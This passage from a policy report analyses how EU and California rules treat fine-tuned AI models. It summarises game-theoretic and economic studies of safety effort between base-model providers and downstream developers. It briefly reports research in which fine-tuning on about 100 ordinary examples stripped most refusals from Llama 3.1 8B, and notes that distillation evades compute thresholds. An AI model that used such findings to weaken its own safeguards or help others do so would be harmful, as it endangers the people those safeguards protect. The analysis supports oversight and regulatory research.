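| Later training as a share of the original | 300% | 22% |
| Does the EU rule make the second company a provider? | Yes | No |
| Total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Is the total above California's threshold? | No | Yes |

California's law is less clear about whether a company must count compute that another company used. If it doesn't have to, neither company in the invented example reaches 10²⁶ operations, and the state has no frontier developer to hold responsible for a model that took more than that to train. If it does, a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above the threshold could become a frontier developer after training on a few hundred examples. The word "material" may protect the startup, but unlike the EU's one-third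 rule, it doesn't give a number to check.

SB 53 also faces opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What a compute threshold misses

The European Commission has sensible reasons for using compute. Many companies have to work out whether they are providers, and compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number they can estimate without running tests. A relative threshold also treats the same modification alike on large and small models. Training a model ten times as large on the same documents takes about ten times as much compute, so a fixed threshold would count only the company with the larger model as a provider. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small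 changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of capability. It is a much worse measure of safety. Guo and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B comply with most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on only 100 ordinary examples. At an assumed 200 tokens per example, their five passes through the data came to 100,000 tokens. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this fine-tuning used about 50 million times less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider.

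Distillation is another weakness. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. A student model's total can therefore stay far below 10²⁵, no matter how capable its teacher is.

The Commission has some room to deal with such cases, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. It could decide that a company had become a provider by deliberately removing the refusals from a leading open-weight model. Applying the rule to a company that weakened refusals by accident would be harder. The company wouldn't know it had made a significant change unless it tested the model, and a company below the threshold has little legal reason to do so.

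The original maker isn't clearly responsible for the change either. The Commission treats a maker's own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, but not training by an independent company. If Kimi K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot has to consider how people might misuse it, which should include fine-tuning away its refusals. Moonshot doesn't have to test each resulting model, and it couldn't find most of them.

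Lowering the threshold to cover these small runs would create paperwork that thousands of startups couldn't afford to complete, and too much of it for regulators to read. A narrower duty would fit the problem better. The law could require any company that releases a fine-tuned model to publish safety test results for both the base model and its own version, however little compute it used.

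## Economic models of safety effort when only one layer is regulated

If the law requires every company that releases a fine-tuned model to test it for safety, the maker of the base model may do less safety work itself. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to work out when such a rule would make the final product less safe than no rule at all. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but doesn't require their suppliers to inspect anything. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect the food.

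### The game

The game's two players are a provider that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as law or healthcare. The simplest version includes only safety, represented by a single number.

A regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both players. The players agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then builds the model with a safety level of s₀. The specialist sees this level, raises it to s₁ and sells the product. Either player can pull out, in which case both get nothing. The payoffs are

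$$U_P = \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2$$

$$U_S = (1-\delta)\, r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

Here U_P is the provider's payoff, U_S is the specialist's payoff, δ is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. Because effort is squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. In the game, customers pay more for a safer product, so both companies do some safety work even without a law.

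### A worked example

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the players split the revenue equally. These values are illustrative, not estimates of a real market.

The game can be solved backward from the specialist's move, which comes last. If the specialist raises safety by x, it earns another 0.5x and pays x², so its best choice is x = 0.25, whatever the provider has done. The provider can predict this, so it expects a profit of 0.5(s₀ + 0.25) − s₀², which is highest at s₀ = 0.25. The product ends up with a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

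Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4. The product already passes at 0.5, but the rule makes it possible for the provider to do no safety work. Starting from zero, the specialist would prefer to stop at 0.25 but has to reach 0.4. That costs 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so the specialist still makes 0.04 and stays in business. The provider gets 0.2 for no effort, more than the 0.1875 it made before. The specialist works harder than before, yet safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

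In this example, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. With a lower floor, the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. If the provider's share were a fifth instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would backfire, because the provider would be doing little safety work to begin with.

| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
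|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Provider must reach 0.1, specialist 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the provider alone raises safety because the specialist builds on a better starting point. Laufer and colleagues found that such a floor never backfires in their game, but that weak floors on both companies can, as in the fifth row.

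A strong floor on the specialist alone raises final safety as much as the shared floor in the last row. But under the specialist-only floor, the provider does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit, so any unexpected cost would drive the specialist out. The shared floor leaves both companies better off than no rule does.

Although the provider and the specialist would both gain from these levels, the provider has no reason to go first unless something binds the specialist to the deal. If the provider invested 0.5, the specialist would still add only 0.25, for a final level of 0.75, and the provider would make 0.125, less than it makes without the deal. Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a commitment device, and suggest this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

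### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues proved that in any game of this form where the players share the revenue, some floor on the specialist backfires. A floor backfires only if it is weak, meaning below the safety level the companies would reach anyway.

In another version of the model, each player invests in both safety and performance. Backfiring still occurs whenever both players would invest in both without a rule. If the market rewards only performance, a weak rule can't backfire because there is no safety work to withdraw. In some simulations where working on both was expensive, a safety floor on the specialist led the provider to work only on performance and leave safety to the specialist.

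The rule can still backfire when the companies bargain over revenue after learning it. The team solved 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits, and found backfiring under all three standard bargaining models.

### Competition rules and subsidies

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modeled policies meant to give consumers a better deal. They measured company profits and consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay), but not safety.

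In their model, one provider sells fine-tuning and hosted access to two competing firms. The provider sets its prices, each firm decides how much data to fine-tune on, and then the firms see each other's quality and set their own prices. A product's quality is the base model's quality plus the amount of fine-tuning data. Demand for firm i's product, when its competitor is firm j, is

$$d_i = 1 - p_i + q_i - \theta_p (p_i - p_j) + \theta_q (q_i - q_j)$$

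where p is price and q is quality. A higher θ_p means that customers switch more readily to a cheaper product, and a higher θ_q means that they switch more readily to a better one. Governments can raise θ_p by making companies show their full prices, and θ_q by punishing false claims, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". The third policy is to pay part of the provider's computing costs. Beijing's city government covers up to 30 percent of such costs and Shenzhen's up to 50 percent.

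| Policy | Consumers | Provider | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Gain if computing and data preparation are expensive, lose if they are cheap | Loses if quality competition is strong, otherwise gains | May gain |
| More quality competition | Always gain | Always gains | Always lose |
| Computing subsidy | Always gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap and the subsidy isn't too large | Always gains | Lose if computing is expensive, otherwise gain |

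Surprisingly, price competition can hurt consumers. A firm that has to cut its price earns less from each improvement, so it buys less fine-tuning. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which restores some of the lost quality, but when costs are low, consumers still end up worse off. In equilibrium, consumer surplus from each product is ½(1 + q − p)², where q is quality and p is price. With a quality of 1 and a price of 0.8, the surplus is 0.72. If competition lowers the price to 0.7 but quality falls to 0.85, the surplus drops to 0.66.

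One paragraph of the paper's policy advice recommends price competition when costs are low and subsidies when they are high. This contradicts the paper's formal results. The table is based on the formal results.

These results don't carry over easily to safety. In this economic model, more fine-tuning data always makes a product better, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments with low-rank fine-tuning, more data also weakened refusals. A subsidy that encouraged more fine-tuning could therefore improve a legal assistant's answers while weakening its safeguards.

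If buyers can see how safe a product is, the result on quality competition is more useful. Publishing safety test results would then help careful companies win customers. In this model, it would also lower downstream firms' profits, so they would have a reason to oppose a rule requiring publication even though their customers would gain.

Qian and colleagues cite Harvey as an example of a firm that fine-tunes OpenAI's models on OpenAI's servers. Harvey has since trained Tenet from Moonshot's downloadable weights, which Moonshot charges nothing to fine-tune. If price competition led Harvey to train less, Moonshot could not respond by cutting its fine-tuning price.

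### The case for and against duties on downstream developers

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, treats the same question as policy analysis, focusing mainly on the EU and Britain. It covers companies that modify a model, by changing its weights or adding software around it, but not those that use a model as it is.

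Williams and colleagues argue for direct duties on companies that modify models mainly because a modification can undo what the law requires of the provider. If a company removes a model's refusals, a regulator with power only over the provider can't act against that company. Modifications can also make a model more capable for little money. Williams and colleagues cite research by Tom Davidson and others in which most of the techniques studied improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. With clear duties, well-meaning companies would also know what to check, and even a simple registration rule would let regulators see who is modifying which models.

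The strongest argument against regulating downstream developers is that there are so many of them. The number of organizations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulators couldn't inspect them all, and compliance costs would be hardest on startups, which could leave the market to a few large companies. Downstream developers may also be unable to comply in any useful way. Those with only hosted access can't look inside the model, and they may not know that their fine-tuning has damaged a safeguard.

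One alternative is to make providers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. They could screen customers, monitor fine-tuning, and leave a margin of safety in their tests for the improvements that others will make. Many already do some of this, although many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models. But a provider could respond to such a rule by banning modifications altogether, storing far more of its customers' data, or setting up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids only the parent company from doing.

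The other alternative is to pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits. Guidance is quick to issue, but companies can easily ignore it. Courts can deal with harms nobody foresaw, and they act only when harm has occurred. But an injured person would struggle to show which company's carelessness caused the harm, and case law develops slowly.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone now. They also recommend that any government that regulates providers make the providers' duties cover the risks of modification. They would then have governments watch for harm from modified models and add duties for some downstream developers if it appears. They admit that confirmed cases of such harm are "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a modification.

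They also suggest that those developers might be ones who build on a base model the law already covers and who either significantly altered its safeguards, on purpose or knowingly, or had some other reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. Such a developer would have to register and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that it had dealt with the risk. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this would catch a company that deliberately removes refusals using very little compute. It would probably miss Fennick, the invented veterinary startup, if fine-tuning on clinic notes accidentally weakened the model's refusals, because the proposal doesn't clearly require developers to test for such a change.

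*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) likewise advises policymakers to look for constraints across the whole ecosystem. Laufer's game supports starting with providers, as Williams and colleagues suggest, since a floor on the provider alone doesn't backfire. But in the game, if regulators later add duties for developers that require less safety than the market already delivers, providers could cut back unless their own floors are high enough to stop them.

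The EU may run into this problem. From December 2027, a startup that builds a hiring tool will have to meet the rules for high-risk products, but if its base model doesn't count as having systemic risk, the model's maker mostly just has to provide documentation. This is close to setting a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone.

### How the assumptions hold up

In the game, the specialist sees exactly how safe the base model is. Real developers usually can't, and EU law requires providers to give them some information, but not safety test results. Suppose the provider in the worked example secretly cuts its safety level from 0.25 to 0. The specialist adds its usual 0.25, believes the product has reached 0.5, and sells it with a safety level of only 0.25. That is worse than the backfiring in the game, and the product breaks the law without the specialist knowing.

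The regulator in the game can also measure safety perfectly. In practice, it would have to choose tests, and companies would work on whatever those tests cover. If a test consisted of five-minute conversations, a toymaker could pass it with a bear that fails after an hour of talking.

Competition between providers should make backfiring less likely. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist makes 0.04 if the provider does no safety work. If a competing provider offered a model with a safety level of 0.25 on the same terms, the specialist would make 0.19 and would switch. The risk of losing the customer would give the first provider a reason not to cut back on safety. Many businesses already pay more than one provider, so some could switch. But competition can only reward safety that buyers can see, and a developer that compares only price and ability won't notice the difference.

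One provider usually serves many specialists, so a rule for one specialist's product can affect the others. If the example has ten identical specialists and no rule, the provider invests 2.5 and every product reaches 2.75. If the law sets a floor of 2.7 for just one product, the provider cuts its effort to 2.25. The regulated product ends up at 2.7, while the other nine fall to 2.5. By this logic, a weak rule for medical software could make legal and financial software less safe. The cut would be smaller if the provider could vary its filters by customer. With a floor of 2.7 on all ten products, the provider would cut its effort to about 1.5.

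The game is a poor model of free weights. A provider that earns nothing from a download has δ = 0, so in the game it would do no safety work, and a rule could not make it do less. But Moonshot also sells hosted access and wants large companies to trust its models, so it has reasons to invest that the game leaves out. It can't weaken a model that people have already downloaded, so any cut in response to a new rule would have to come in the next release. Duties on the provider work poorly for models already downloaded, so the case for duties on the developer is strongest for these models.

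The assumption that safety only accumulates is the hardest to defend. In the game, the specialist starts from the provider's safety level and cannot reduce it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce safety, but leave this for later work. If fine-tuning destroyed half of the provider's contribution, the provider would earn half as much from each unit of safety and would choose 0.125 in the example instead of 0.25, even with no regulation.

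Some harms also fall on people who never buy the product. A law firm will pay for a model that doesn't invent cases, but it gains little from one that refuses to help strangers attack a power company. The game therefore describes efforts to prevent errors that customers notice much better than it describes efforts to prevent cyberattacks. Companies' efforts to prevent cyberattacks depend more on law, reputation and their own values.

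Contracts can do some of what regulation does in the game. OpenAI's new agreement with SpaceX includes stronger protections on the use of its models, and a large customer could demand a minimum standard from its provider. Fennick, which accepted standard terms, doesn't have the bargaining power to do this. These terms work only if each side can check on the other.

Under most of these changes, there still seems to be a real risk that a provider will do less when someone else has to do more. The size of the cut, and whether it exceeds what the specialist adds, depend on numbers nobody has measured. The finding that both companies profit from a shared floor is more fragile, because it depends on customers paying for safety they can see. Laufer writes that the game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

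### Data that could test the predictions

If the rule backfired, final products would bunch just above the legal minimum, because the specialist would do only what the law required, and base models would score worse than before the rule. Detecting both effects would require testing the base model and the finished product separately with the same questions. Testing only the product could show that safety had fallen, but not which company had cut back.

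Researchers would also need to know how provider income changes when a product becomes safer. Most providers charge by the token and don't take a share of their customers' revenue, so δ has no direct counterpart in their contracts. Comparing usage records from before and after a published safety failure would give a rough estimate.

In Qian and colleagues' results, whether price competition helps or hurts consumers depends on the costs of computing and data preparation, but data on these costs are missing. The paper gives one example of scale, that Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions, or eight minutes each. With similar figures from many firms, along with what they paid for fine-tuning, researchers could tell which side of the threshold a market is on.

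The EU's hiring rules offer a good opportunity for a test. Researchers could measure how current base models handle job applications, repeat the tests on new models after December 2027, and compare the change with any change in uses the rules don't cover. They would have to start well before that date, because providers may adjust early and nobody can test a hosted model once its provider withdraws it.
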